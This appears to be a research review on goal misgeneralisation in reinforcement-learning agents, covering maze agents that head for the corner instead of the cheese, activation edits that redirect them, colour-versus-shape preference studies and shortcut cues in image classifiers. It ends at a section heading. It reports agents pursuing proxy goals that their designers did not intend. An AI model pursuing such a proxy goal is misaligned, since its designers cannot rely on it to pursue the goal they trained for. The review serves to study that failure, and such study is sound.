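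The border can influence every cell of the last map. Trumpp, Çağatan and colleagues calculate in *Higher Resolution, Better Generalization* (2026) that each cell can depend on a window 141 pixels wide, more than twice the width of the picture. By the same arithmetic, a cell halfway through the maze agent's network depends on a window at most 45 pixels wide, or about 18 of the 25 squares across the maze.

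### Eleven channels that track the cheese

Ulisse Mini, Alexander Turner and colleagues examined the inside of one of these networks in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*. In its training mazes, the cheese was somewhere in the top-right five by five squares. They looked at a layer about halfway through the network, which has 128 channels of 16 by 16 cells, or 32,768 values. They inspected the channels while moving the cheese around and found 11 whose positive values followed it.

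To check that these channels influence the agent through the location of the cheese, they replaced the values in all 11 with values from another maze. They measured the effect at the square where the routes to the cheese and to the corner split. When the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, the agent's most likely move changed in 40 per cent of 200 mazes. When the cheese was in the same place, the move changed in 11 per cent, which suggests that the channels also carry a little other information. Averaged over all squares of 30 mazes, the agent's move probabilities changed much less, by 1.26 and 0.88 per cent respectively, and the researchers say the effect was weaker than they expected.

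They could also often send the mouse to a chosen part of the maze by setting the corresponding value in channel 55 to +5.5. To measure this, they removed the cheese and took the geometric mean of the probabilities of the moves along the shortest route to each target. In 13-by-13 mazes, the average was 0.647 when they edited channel 55 and 0.695 when they edited all 11 channels. Putting real cheese at the target worked better than either, so the network must have other ways of tracking cheese. All the methods worked less well for targets far from the route to the top right-hand corner.

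Mini and colleagues also recorded the layer's values with and without cheese, and subtracted the difference, which they call the cheese vector, whenever the agent chose a move. This made the mouse much less likely to go for the cheese, but adding the vector had no effect. The vector worked in other mazes only if their cheese was within about two squares of the original position, which suggests that subtracting it mostly hides cheese at one place. Adding a similar vector for the corner drew the mouse towards the corner, but subtracting it did not keep the mouse away.

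It is debatable whether these edits change the agent's goal. In the comments on the original blog version of *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, a reader asked why channel 55 should count as part of a motivation to seek cheese, when it may only encode the agent's belief about where the cheese is. One of the researchers replied that changing that belief is one way to retarget the agent's motivation. The reader's description fits the evidence better. The edits change where the agent goes, but they don't explain why it sometimes has accurate information about the cheese and still walks to the corner.

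### Is there a single proxy goal?

The agent's choice between cheese and corner is fairly predictable. Mini and colleagues collected 5,239 runs in which the two routes parted and the cheese lay outside the training region, and the agent reached the cheese in 71.4 per cent of them. A statistical model that used three distances predicted the outcome correctly in 82.4 per cent of the runs. The agent was more likely to reach the cheese when the cheese was closer to the top right-hand corner, fewer steps away, or closer in a straight line. The last factor is odd, because the agent sees the entire maze and only the number of steps affects its reward.

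The agent trained on the five-by-five region is still drawn to the corner, even though a mouse that went to the corner square and stopped would usually miss the cheese. People often describe inductive bias as a tie-breaker that decides among the goals that earn the most reward. That account fits a network trained with the cheese always on the corner square, where going to the corner and going to the cheese earn the same reward. It doesn't explain the five-by-five result well, because going to the corner square and stopping should have lost to going to the cheese on reward alone.

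In the blog version, the researchers prefer to describe the network in terms of shard theory, as a collection of circuits that become more or less active depending on the situation and compete to decide the next move. They conclude that it has not learned a single misgeneralised goal.

This is a good argument against treating "cheese" and "corner" as the only candidates. But the choice may be between whole policies. "Head for the top right until the cheese is near, then fetch it" would earn almost as much reward in the training mazes as "go to the cheese", so inductive bias could still have decided between them. The first policy also roughly describes what the agent does outside the training mazes, although in one maze the mouse came within three squares of the cheese and still left for the corner.

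This behaviour changed with the training data even though the architecture stayed the same. Mini and colleagues also examined networks trained with smaller and larger cheese regions. Neither the network trained with cheese on the corner square nor the one trained with cheese in a two-by-two region pursued cheese at all outside the top right-hand five-by-five region.

### A channel that points up

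*Localizing Goal Misgeneralization in a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), a follow-up on the same agent, traces part of the failure to the last convolutional layer, just before flattening. It uses two mazes that differ by one wall, so that the route to the cheese leads up in one and right in the other, and rotates both to make eight pictures. Channel 121 stood out because its values added up to about 36 in the two pictures where the mouse had to go up, and to between 1 and 11 in the other six.

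When the cheese was in its training region, a sum above 30 meant that the route to the cheese almost certainly led up. When the cheese was elsewhere, a high sum no longer reliably indicated an upward route, but the mouse still went up in 95 per cent of the mazes with high sums. The channel had apparently learned something closer to "the way to the top right leads up". Channel 73 behaved almost identically for moves to the right.

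The author then put the cheese in the bottom right-hand corner of 1,000 mazes and altered channel 121. The agent found the cheese in 52 per cent of the mazes, up from 40 per cent. So the channel contributes to the failures, but most of them remained. The author suggests that many such channels each make a particular move more likely, and that the later layers add up their effects. One guess is that the conflict arose because the agent first learned to go to the corner, then began learning to go to the cheese, and stopped improving once it succeeded in every training maze, before the old habit had disappeared.

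This finding weakens the case for blaming flattening alone. The author summed channel 121 over all positions. Average pooling does the same and then divides by 64, so a pooling layer would have received the same misleading signal. In this network, the confusion between cheese and corner already begins in the convolutional layers, perhaps partly because of the padding or the maze's outer edge. A network trained with pooling from the start might form different channels, but nobody seems to have tried this on the maze agent.

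### Other agents store their targets differently

The CoinRun agent may not store the location of its intended goal. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, gave such an agent the option of asking for help in unfamiliar situations. Methods that used the agent's internal state to decide when to ask requested help only after the agent had made mistakes. Further investigation suggested that the internal state did not represent the coin. If so, the agent has no coin channels that could be edited to redirect it. It probably differs from the mouse in this way because the mouse had to search a region for its cheese in training, while the CoinRun agent could collect every coin without looking for it.

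An agent with several targets can also reuse the same channels for all of them. *How Does an Agent with Multiple Goals Choose a Target?*, a summary of a master's thesis from the University of Cape Town, describes a smaller network with five convolutional layers. The network plays Heist, a maze game in which it must collect a blue, a green and a red key, in that order, before it can reach a gem. In a test maze without locks, the network still went for the blue key first 93 per cent of the time.

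This network uses the same channels for every key, and they respond to different keys at different strengths. Strongly negative values mark the areas that the agent still has to visit. Adding 4.8 to every value in one layer made the agent go for the green key first in 94 per cent of trials. Setting the values for three arms of a four-armed maze to zero sent it into the remaining arm every time. The author cautions that a transformer might solve the same task differently.

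Convolutional agents can also store whole plans as maps. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* identifies channels for particular directions in an agent that plays the box-pushing puzzle game Sokoban. A high value at a location in one of these channels means that the agent will push a box from there in the channel's direction. In both agents, the position of a value within the map encodes where to go.

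### Averaging instead of flattening

Replacing flattening with average pooling generally makes agents better at unseen levels. Trumpp and colleagues tested the change in 2025 on all 16 Procgen games. Their largest network with pooling scored 17 per cent higher on unseen levels than their largest one with flattening, and had 35 per cent fewer parameters.

In one game, they also shifted the agent and the other characters across a still background and measured how much the agent's move probabilities changed. The probabilities changed a lot with position in the flattened network and much less in the pooled network. Averaging to a two-by-two grid, which keeps a little information about location, gave intermediate results.

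The gains were largest in games where the picture does not follow the agent, such as the maze game. In CoinRun, flattening did better on the easy setting, especially early in training, but this advantage shrank on the hard setting with longer training. This fits the idea that position relative to the agent is useful information.

Trumpp and colleagues (2026) varied the image resolution. Doubling the image's width and height quadruples the number of positions, and therefore the number of weights in the layer after flattening. At 112 by 112 pixels, the standard-width network would need about 1.6 million weights in that layer, while the pooled network would still need 8,192. The pooled network's best score was 28 per cent higher than the flattened network's. Higher resolution improved scores a lot in the maze game but only a little in CoinRun.

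It is not clear how much of the benefit comes from removing information about position. Pooling also shrinks a very large layer, and the 2026 study found that shrinking it in other ways helped too. *Mind the GAP! The Challenges of Scale in Pixel-based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which arrived at pooling independently, attributes the gains to a small, well-structured connection between the two parts of the network.

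*Global Pooling, More than Meets the Eye* found that a network's channels can still carry position after pooling. The 2026 study describes pooling as removing all coordinates, but that holds only for the averaging step.

These results are all scores on unseen levels, which do not show which goal an agent pursues. An unseen CoinRun level still has its coin at the right-hand end, so an agent that ignores the coin can get a perfect score. In the ordinary maze game, the cheese can be anywhere during training, so agents cannot learn the corner as a proxy for it. To find out whether pooling reduces goal misgeneralisation, researchers would have to train agents that use pooling and agents that use flattening with the cheese in the corner, then test them with it elsewhere.

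### What attention would change

A transformer receives position information at the start. Suppose that patch $i$ has content $x_i$ and position vector $p_i$, and that the matrices $Q$ and $K$ produce its query and key. Before scaling, the score that determines how much patch $i$ draws on patch $j$ is

$$(Qx_i)\cdot(Kx_j)+(Qx_i)\cdot(Kp_j)+(Qp_i)\cdot(Kx_j)+(Qp_i)\cdot(Kp_j).$$

The first term compares content with content, so the patch that contains the mouse can attend to the cheese anywhere in the picture. The second compares content with position, so the same patch can attend to the top right-hand corner whatever is there. If the cheese is always in that corner during training, both terms lead to the same patch. Attention therefore makes both the intended goal and the proxy easier to compute.

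How the network combines its patches at the end also matters a good deal. The agents in *Vision Pretraining for Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) stack the pictures from all their cameras into a single input. A vision transformer turns this input into 81 patches, processes them with attention, and then flattens the result, so the next layer has separate weights for each position, as in the maze agent. Calling one agent "convolutional" and the other "a transformer" can therefore hide that both have the same kind of position-specific layer.

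*Sparse Masked Attention Policies for Reliable Generalization* (Horsch, Engwegen and colleagues, 2026) compares the ordinary performance of attention-based and convolutional agents, both trained on 200 levels of each of ten Procgen games, with ten seeds. The attention agents are hybrids, in which convolutional layers extract features and attention then combines them with their positions. In a third design, the network learns to switch off most of the connections between patches. The table gives average returns, with a maximum of 10 in both games.

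| Agent | CoinRun, training levels | CoinRun, unseen levels | Maze, training levels | Maze, unseen levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 9.78 | 8.92 | 9.26 | 4.69 |
| Attention | 9.68 | 8.42 | 5.78 | 4.88 |
| Sparse attention | 9.51 | 8.84 | 9.77 | 5.41 |

The plain attention agent did slightly worse than the convolutional agent on unseen CoinRun levels and about equally well on unseen mazes, although the attention agent never learned its training mazes well. Other games showed large differences in both directions. In Leaper, the attention agent scored 8.88 on unseen levels, compared with 3.71 for the convolutional agent, but in Chaser it scored 2.71, compared with 6.12. Horsch and colleagues used the same training settings for every design and note that tuning the settings for each game could narrow the gaps.

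In *Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning with ConvNets and Vision Transformers under Data Augmentation*, Hansen, Su and Wang (2021) trained convolutional and pure vision transformer agents on simulated control tasks, then tested them with unfamiliar visuals. They found the vision transformers especially prone to overfitting, and suggest that altering the training images may matter more for them than for convolutional networks. But an agent that fails because the background has changed colour may have lost its skill rather than pursued another goal.

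No published study seems to test an attention-based or vision-transformer agent for goal misgeneralisation in games like these. Sparse attention would be interesting to test because its training penalises the network for keeping more than a small share of its connections. In ordinary CoinRun levels, the end wall and the coin carry the same information, so the network could use fewer connections by ignoring the coin.

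## Colour or shape: what maze agents pursue when two cues come apart

In another maze experiment, Langosco and colleagues made position useless as a cue by training an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line that could appear anywhere in the maze. The agent could recognise this goal by colour, shape or both. After training, they replaced the line with a red line and a yellow gem. The agent occasionally got stuck in a corner, but it usually went to the gem, choosing it 89 per cent of the time (n = 102), excluding cases in which it had to cross the red line to get there.

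Choosing yellow objects over lines is goal misgeneralisation only if the designers wanted the agent to collect lines rather than yellow objects. The training reward fits both goals, so the agent's consistent choice must come from some inductive bias, and the convolutional network is an obvious candidate. Two later studies trained hundreds of convolutional agents and gave them similar choices. In one, most agents at first seemed to prefer colour, while in the other, shape usually mattered more. Neither study tested a transformer, so they can show how much convolution explains, but not how the two architectures differ.

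### A line that was often invisible

Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, began by rerunning the original code and noticed that the agent often could not see the objects clearly. The game draws each maze at 512 by 512 pixels, then shrinks the image to 64 by 64 for the agent. In the largest mazes, which are 25 squares across, this leaves each square two or three pixels wide. In a sample of 100 levels, the shrinking erased the line about half the time and the gem about a fifth of the time. The objects that remained were one to four coloured pixels, which leaves very little shape to recognise.

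The objects also had unintended differences. The line and the gem were slightly different shades of yellow, and the red line had a few yellow pixels. Ramanauskas and Şimşek consider the original result relatively weak for these reasons, since an agent that can't see the red line isn't choosing colour over shape.

They built a simpler version to remove these problems. The maze was always five squares by five and filled the picture, so each square was about 13 pixels wide and the shapes were visible. They redrew the objects in pure colours and removed dead ends so the agent could always reach either object without crossing the other. Training one agent now took about 40 minutes of GPU time instead of 40 hours. The first agent they trained still preferred the yellow gem to the red line, so poor visibility cannot be the whole explanation.

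With the faster version, they trained over 1,000 agents and tested them in more than 10 million episodes. They measured competence by episode length. Trained agents took about 4 steps on average to reach an object, and random agents took about 96. To measure preference, they first needed to know how often an agent would step on the wrong object by accident, so they put an invisible object in the maze alongside a yellow line. Agents walked over the invisible object about 20 per cent of the time on their way to the line. An agent that picks one object 80 per cent of the time therefore shows the strongest preference this test can detect. The original 89 per cent is not directly comparable, because it excludes cases where the red line blocked the way.

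### Choosing by colour channel

A convolutional network receives a colour picture as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue. Each filter in its first layer has separate weights for each channel, and a channel whose weights are close to zero has almost no effect on the filter's output. Pure yellow is full red plus full green with no blue, so an agent can learn to find a yellow line through the red channel, the green channel or both. All three work equally well in training. Against a black background, the channels contain the following objects.

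| Object | Red channel | Green channel | Blue channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow line (training goal) | visible | visible | invisible |
| Yellow gem | visible | visible | invisible |
| Red line | visible | invisible | invisible |
| Green line | invisible | visible | invisible |
| Blue line | invisible | invisible | visible |

An agent that relies on the green channel will go to the yellow gem rather than the red line because it cannot see the red line. Someone watching it would conclude that it prefers yellow to lines.

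Ramanauskas and Şimşek tested this explanation by changing the colour of the line. They trained 100 agents, which differed only in their seeds, on mazes with textured backgrounds. Most strongly preferred the yellow gem to a red line, though several had no preference. When the line was green, many agents preferred the line, while others still preferred the gem. When the line was blue, some agents no longer acted competently. The agents behaved differently in each test, although a person would see the same choice between colour and shape in all three.

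The textures contained uneven amounts of the three colours, which could have made one channel more useful than another. Ramanauskas and Şimşek therefore trained 100 new agents on plain black backgrounds. The results for the red and green lines then looked much more alike. When the agents had to choose between a red line and a green line, about as many preferred red as green, and many had no strong preference, which suggests that they had learned to use both channels.

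If the explanation is right, agents that prefer a green line to a red line should also prefer the yellow gem to the red line. A linear regression across the 100 agents confirmed this. An agent's choice between two lines of different colours accounted for 56 per cent of the variation in how strongly agents seem to prefer colour to shape ($R^2 = 0.56$). The researchers had expected a closer fit.

Shape may be part of the missing explanation. The yellow gem and the green line are equally bright in the green channel, so an agent that uses only that channel and still prefers the line must be using something other than brightness, most likely shape. One agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem. Ramanauskas and Şimşek suggest that it had learned both cues but gave more weight to shape.

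Another result remains unexplained. The researchers trained 100 agents to reach a red line on a black background and expected no goal misgeneralisation, because the line appears in only one colour channel. When these agents had to choose between a yellow line and a red gem, about half pursued each. Some networks may have learned negative weights for the green channel, which would make a yellow object look less like the goal than a red one, but nobody seems to have checked this.

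### The same network with 512 seeds

In these experiments, the seed set both the network's starting weights and the mazes it trained on. Changing the seed could change which object an agent preferred, even when the architecture, the algorithm and the kind of training stayed the same.

To look for rarer differences, Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 agents to reach a white line, which is visible in all three colour channels, and tested each agent on 11 pairs of objects. Two agents seemed to ignore the blue channel, since they did not prefer the original white line to a yellow one. Another performed worse than a random agent when each line was visible in only one channel, and it strongly preferred purple lines.

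Only one of the 512 agents strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly competent. As in the original experiment, the choice was between an object of exactly the right colour, here the gem, and one of the right shape. A strong preference for the colour match was common when the goal was yellow and the alternative was red, but it almost disappeared when the goal was white and the alternative was yellow, although the network design was the same. The likely reason is that a yellow line is visible in two of the three channels that show a white one, so few agents would have missed it.

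A developer who trained only one agent in each setting could easily draw the wrong conclusion about the architecture's inductive bias. Outliers would be even harder to find among large models, because nobody can afford to train one 512 times.

### Agents that mostly follow shape

*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, by Jason Brown and Edward Young, covers many more combinations of colour and shape. Its agents move through eight-by-eight mazes in which about a fifth of the squares are walls. There are 12 possible goals, each a black, red or blue cross, plus, diamond or ring. Brown and Young trained one agent on each goal for 3 million steps. They then made eight copies of each agent and trained each copy for another 3 million steps on a different one of the eight red or black goals. This produced 96 two-stage agents, for a total of 108 with the 12 single-stage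 ones.

In testing, each agent played 100 episodes with each of the 276 possible pairs of 24 objects, which included a new colour (green) and two new shapes. Training did not determine what an agent should do when it saw two objects that it had never seen together.

The agents could have behaved erratically, but their choices were mostly consistent. Brown and Young gave every object a score for each agent using the Elo system, which is best known for rating chess players. If objects $A$ and $B$ have scores $V_A$ and $V_B$, the system predicts that the agent will choose $A$ with probability

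$$\frac{1}{1+10^{-(V_A-V_B)/400}}.$$

This formula cannot represent an agent that prefers crosses to rings, rings to diamonds and diamonds to crosses. Brown and Young calculated the scores from three-quarters of the pairs and used them to predict which object would be preferred in the rest. Excluding near-ties, 89.73 per cent of these predictions were correct. That figure covers almost 300 agents, including those from 190 further training runs, many of which used a distractor (a second object that earned no reward).

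On average, shape influenced these choices more than colour, but some colours mattered more than some shapes. The agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red objects, while the agent trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red objects and only weakly preferred diamonds.

Agents trained in two stages also kept their earlier goals. For example, an agent trained first on a blue diamond and then on a cross still valued blue objects and diamonds, as well as crosses. When the two goals shared a feature, the agent came to value that feature more and learned less about the new one. An agent trained on a red diamond and then on a red cross valued crosses far less than an agent trained only on the red cross. The order of the two stages made a clear difference only when the goals shared a feature.

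### Predicting goals from the training history

Brown and Young developed a method called latent policy gradients to predict these preferences. It simulates a much simpler learner that goes through the same sequence of goals, without examining the trained network's internals.

The first step is to give every feature a value. An object's features form a list $\phi$, with a 1 for each feature it has and a 0 for each one it lacks. The learner has a short list of adjustable numbers, $w$, and a matrix $S$ that controls how easily it learns each feature. The value of an object is

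$$v=\phi\cdot Sw,$$

which is the sum of the values of its colour and its shape.

The second step turns values into choices. When objects $a$ and $b$ are both in the maze, the learner reaches $a$ first with probability

$$P(a)=\frac{e^{v_a}}{e^{v_a}+e^{v_b}+1}.$$

The 1 represents the possibility that it reaches neither object before time runs out.

The third step simulates training. With only the goal in the maze, the learner reaches it with probability $p=e^{v_g}/(e^{v_g}+1)$. Training should increase $p$, but real agents are not perfect, so the method also rewards a little randomness. It maximises

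$$J=p+\tau\,h(p),\qquad h(p)=-p\log p-(1-p)\log(1-p),$$

where $h$ is the entropy of the outcome and $\tau$ controls how much it counts. The gradient is a product of three parts. The derivative of $J$ with respect to $p$ is $1+\tau\log\frac{1-p}{p}$, which equals $1-\tau v_g$. The derivative of $p$ with respect to $v_g$ is $p(1-p)$, and the derivative of $v_g$ with respect to $w$ is $S^{T}\phi_g$. Together they give

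$$\nabla_w J=(1-\tau v_g)\,p(1-p)\,S^{T}\phi_g.$$

The learner therefore keeps increasing the values of the goal's features until the goal as a whole is worth $1/\tau$, and then it stops. If training has a second stage, the learner starts it with the values left over from the first. If training continues until the gradient is zero, each stage has the effect

$$w_{\text{new}}=w_{\text{old}}+\frac{1/\tau-v_g}{\lVert S^{T}\phi_g\rVert^2}\,S^{T}\phi_g,$$

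where $v_g$ is the value of the goal at the start of that stage.

The last step is to apply the choice rule to pairs of objects that the agent has not seen.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are only two features, red and cross. $S$ has 1 for red, 2 for cross and zeros elsewhere, $\tau$ is 0.5, and both values start at zero. Training on a red cross continues until the two values add up to $1/\tau=2$. Each feature's strength scales both how fast $w$ changes and how $w$ becomes a value, so cross gains four times as much as red. The values end at 1.6 for cross and 0.4 for red.

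Suppose the learner is then trained further on a red object whose shape has no value. The table shows whether it would afterwards choose a cross that isn't red or a red object that isn't a cross.

| Training | Value of red | Value of cross | Chooses cross | Chooses red | Reaches neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 0.4 | 1.6 | 67% | 20% | 13% |
| Red cross, then red object | 2.0 | 1.6 | 37% | 55% | 7% |
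| Red object, then red cross | 2.0 | 0 | 11% | 79% | 11% |

In the second row, the cross keeps its value through a stage that contained no crosses, because nothing in that stage caused the learner to lower it. In the third row, red is already worth 2 when the cross first appears. The goal already has its full value, so the gradient is zero and the learner never learns to value crosses. Psychologists call a similar effect in animal learning "blocking", and models of it partly inspired Brown and Young's work. The effect was milder in their real agents, where earlier training on red reduced the value of the cross but did not eliminate it.

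### How well the method works

The real model has ten features. Brown and Young fitted 57 numbers (the entries of $S$, the value of $\tau$ and a common starting value for $w$) to the observed choices of 298 agents. Each agent's network has 4.8 million parameters.

The fitted model identified the preferred object in 87.71 per cent of the pairs that were not near-ties. This fell to 79.03 per cent when Brown and Young ignored the chance of reaching neither object and considered only the relative preference between the two. Both figures come from the data used to fit the model, but its average error was only slightly larger for agents held out of the fitting (0.153 compared with 0.151, where random guessing gives 0.368). A model fitted only to single-stage agents also predicted the two-stage agents much better than random guessing.

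A version of the model that was given an agent's training goals, but not their order, did almost as well, scoring 87.10 per cent. A version given only the last goal scored 77.28 per cent. So an agent's earlier goals matter a lot for predicting its preferences, while their order adds little on average, though Brown and Young acknowledge that their model may not fully capture the effects of order.

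Their experiments used one network design, one training algorithm and one kind of maze, with a single seed for each agent. The single seed matters for the case studies, since Ramanauskas and Şimşek showed that a new seed can reverse a preference, but it matters less for averages over dozens of agents. The method also assumes that an object's value is the sum of its features' values. This assumption would fail for an agent that valued red crosses but not other red objects or other crosses.

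The larger limitation is that $S$ comes from the behaviour of already trained agents, so it shows which features were easy to learn but not why. The matrix $SS^{T}$ gives a strength for each feature. The strengths for the features of the training goals are as follows.

| Feature | Fitted strength |
|---|---|
| Cross | 8.88 |
| Ring | 6.14 |
| Plus | 6.12 |
| Blue | 4.84 |
| Red | 4.52 |
| Diamond | 3.50 |
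| Black | 1.59 |

Brown and Young interpret this matrix as the similarity between objects "as judged by the policy network architecture". But some of its entries depend on the maze. Black is probably weak because the walls are also black, so an agent drawn to black would run into them. Diamonds and filled circles are fairly similar, presumably because they look alike at 16 by 16 pixels. If the walls had been red, the same network might have produced different results.

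### Why one study found colour and the other shape

The choice of objects could account for much of the disagreement. Red and blue both rank above diamond in the table, so a study that used only diamonds as goals would have suggested that convolutional agents prefer colour. Langosco and colleagues tested one shape, a thin diagonal line, against one colour. Nobody knows where that line would rank, but it could easily be nearer to the diamond than to the cross.

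The image encoding probably mattered too. In the maze with a black background, a pure red object is invisible in the green and blue channels. Brown and Young used black objects as goals, so the open squares in their mazes must have been lighter than black. If those squares were white, a red cross and a blue cross would appear in the green channel as identical dark crosses on a light background. An agent that used the green channel would follow shape and ignore the difference between red and blue. This would also fit the behaviour of agents trained on a white line, which seldom preferred colour when the alternative was clearly visible. Ramanauskas and Şimşek also found that a grey background, which made every line visible in all three channels, removed the difference between their red-line and green-line tests. But neither study tested the other's objects on different backgrounds, so this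 explanation remains a hypothesis.

Differences in the mazes explain less. The original agent often saw an object as only a few pixels, which would favour colour, while each object in Brown and Young's mazes occupied 16 by 16 pixels. But the preference for the yellow gem persisted in the simplified maze, where a square was almost as large. Position can't explain the difference either, because the goal moved during training in all three experiments.

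The training also differed, and the effects of this are hard to assess. Brown and Young penalised every step by 0.1 and trained for 3 million steps per stage, while Ramanauskas and Şimşek rewarded only reaching the goal and trained for 10 million steps. All the agents learned with PPO. The single-stage agents in both studies learned from one goal at a time. The preference for shape was already there after the first stage, so the second stage can't have caused it.

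The two studies used different convolutional networks. Ramanauskas and Şimşek kept the residual network of Langosco and colleagues, which has 15 convolutional layers. Brown and Young used an older design with three, and its first filters are eight pixels wide. One filter covers a quarter of an object's area and might detect the arm of a cross in a single step, which could contribute to the preference for shape. Training both networks in both mazes would be an easy way to test this.

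### What convolution can explain

Brown and Young attribute the preference for shape to the inductive biases of convolutional networks, but neither of the two earlier studies they cite supports such a general claim. In *Learning Inductive Biases with Simple Neural Networks*, Feinman and Lake (2018) trained small convolutional networks to name objects. The networks learned to prefer shape when the names depended on shape, and colour when the names depended on colour, and they needed less data to learn the colour preference. In *Cognitive Psychology for Deep Neural Networks*, Ritter, Barrett and colleagues (2017) found a preference for shape over colour in networks trained on photographs, but they attribute it partly to the way people label photographs. The strength of the preference also varied between 15 networks with the same design and almost the same accuracy.

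Hill, Clark and colleagues (2017) tested the role of training more directly in *Understanding Early Word Learning in Situated Artificial Agents*. They put a convolutional agent in a simulated room with two objects, gave it a one-word instruction, and rewarded it for bumping into the object that matched the word. Some words named shapes, others named colours, and a few invented words were ambiguous. For example, "dax" might always refer to a black pencil, and neither black objects nor pencils appeared with any other word. In the test, the agent was given "dax" and had to choose between a blue pencil and a black fork.

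Agents chose by colour after learning eight colour words and no shape words, and even after learning eight of each. They chose by shape only after training on 20 shape words and no colour words. Hill and colleagues suggest that agents favour colour because it is directly available in the pixels, while shape has to be worked out. *What shapes feature representations?* (Hermann and Lampinen, 2020) reports a similar preference for colour in image classifiers. Hill and colleagues also conclude that the preference for shape in networks trained on photographs comes more from the training data than from convolution.

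Convolutional agents have preferred colour, shape or neither, depending on their objects, backgrounds, earlier goals and seeds, so knowing that a new agent is convolutional does not reliably predict which cue it will prefer. The architecture still matters, because it determines how the network can combine the channels and how many layers it needs to recognise a shape. But the colour-channel explanation could also apply to a vision transformer, which first multiplies every pixel value in a patch by a learned weight. It has separate weights for red, green and blue, so it can ignore a channel just as easily. If someone trained one to find a yellow line on a black background, it could rely on either of the same two channels, and its preference might also change with the seed.

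## Convolutional networks and vision transformers given the same choice of cues

Image classifiers allow the direct comparison that the agent experiments lack, because researchers can show every network the same pictures. In *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) gave a fully connected network, a convolutional network and a vision transformer a task that could be solved equally well using any one of four cues.

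### Four cues that always agree

The researchers added colour to pictures from DSprites, a synthetic collection of simple shapes on a black background. They divided colour, shape, scale and orientation into three classes each and made all four change together. In training, the first class might contain only small red squares at one angle, and the second only larger green ellipses at another. Position varied at random. Four cues with three values each make $3^4=81$ combinations, and the training pictures contained only three of them. As with the cheese that is always in the corner, more than one rule fits the training data, but here there are four candidates instead of two.

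The researchers then tested the networks on all 81 combinations. If $X$ is a picture whose cues have the values $i_1,\dots,i_4$, the score of network $f$ on cue $k$ is

$$\text{acc}_k(f)=\frac{1}{3^4}\sum_{i_1,\dots,i_4}\Pr\big[f(X_{i_1,\dots,i_4})=i_k\big].$$

A network that uses only colour will score 100 per cent on colour and 33.3 per cent on each other cue, because each of those cues agrees with colour a third of the time. For the same reason, a network's scores on any two cues cannot add up to more than 133.3 per cent.

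All three networks preferred colour. The fully connected network and the vision transformer scored close to 100 per cent on colour and about a third on everything else, so shape, scale and orientation had almost no effect on their answers. The convolutional network, a 20-layer residual network called ResNet20, also favoured colour by a wide margin, but scale, shape and orientation, in that order, had some influence. The ranking held over 10 runs with different starting weights. When the researchers removed colour from the tied cues, scale became the preferred cue.

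The transformer was trained with stochastic gradient descent and the other two networks with Adam, so the gap between the transformer and ResNet20 may not come from architecture. Adam alone can't explain why ResNet20 was less extreme, because the fully connected network also used Adam and was as extreme as the transformer. The agreement between the three networks is the stronger result because it held across different optimisers and architectures.

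It is also much steadier than the preferences Ramanauskas and Şimşek found in their maze agents, which could reverse with a new random seed. One likely reason is that the agents had to respond to colours they had not seen in training, while the mixed DSprites pictures only recombine familiar ones.

Scimeca and colleagues repeated the test on UTKFace, a set of labelled face photographs, with ethnicity, gender and age as the tied cues. All three networks favoured ethnicity, then gender, then age, but no cue dominated as colour had. The three cues together did not explain the networks' perfect accuracy on pictures like those in training, so the networks probably also used unlabelled cues.

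### Simple rules and the space of weights

Scimeca and colleagues explain the shared ranking by the number of ways a network can implement each rule. Every setting of the network's weights is a point in a parameter space with one dimension per weight, and the network computes the same function at many different points. Training on the tied pictures can end at any point where the network classifies them correctly. At some of these points the network relies on colour and at others on shape, but it can't rely wholly on both, because the two cues give different answers on the mixed pictures. If the colour points fill much more of the space, training is more likely to end at one of them.

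The reason for expecting this comes from *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018). It uses Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given result. If someone picks a network's weights at random, the probability that the network computes the function $f$ has a ceiling:

$$p(f)\lesssim 2^{-a\tilde K(f)+b}.$$

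Here $\tilde K(f)$ approximates the complexity of $f$, and the constants $a>0$ and $b$ are the same for every function. With $a=1$, a rule that takes 20 more bits to describe has an upper bound about a million times lower. Because the inequality gives only an upper bound, it implies that complex rules are rare but doesn't guarantee that any particular simple rule is common.

Nobody can compute Kolmogorov complexity exactly, so Scimeca and colleagues used a substitute. They trained versions of ResNet20 with different numbers of channels and recorded how many parameters it took to learn each cue with less than 1 per cent training error. They also took a network that had learned to use one cue, shifted its weights, retrained it on the tied pictures for 50 passes, and measured how large the shift had to be before the network changed cues. A larger shift indicates that the original rule has a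 wider basin of attraction.

| Cue | Parameters needed | Place in ResNet20's preferences | Place by width of basin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 1,200 | 1 | 1 |
| Scale | 4,600 | 2 | 3 |
| Shape | 17,600 | 3 | 2 |
| Orientation | more than 273,000 | 4 | 4 |

The parameter counts match the order of preference exactly. The basins put shape ahead of scale, although the network preferred scale.

The researchers also measured how the loss, the quantity that training reduces, responded to changes in a network's weights. It stayed low around a network that used colour but rose steeply around one that used orientation. Flatter regions, where the loss changes less, have more volume. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) explains that a region twice as flat along each of $N$ weights has $2^N$ times the volume, a factor of about $10^{30}$ for only 100 weights. The researchers also traced a curved path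 of near-zero loss from a colour solution to an orientation solution, and the networks along it used colour until close to the orientation end. In the face experiments, however, the loss rose more steeply around gender solutions than around age solutions, although the networks preferred gender.

Scimeca and colleagues measured cue preferences in all three architectures, but parameter counts, basins, flatness and paths only in ResNet20. They inferred that training finds colour solutions because these fill more of the parameter space. However, a path or a neighbourhood covers very little of a space with hundreds of thousands of dimensions. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* also notes that solutions can be plentiful because they occupy many small regions, which a test around one solution would miss. The parameter counts show how hard each cue is for a convolutional network to learn, but a transformer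 might need more or fewer parameters for shape.

### Does training resemble a random draw?

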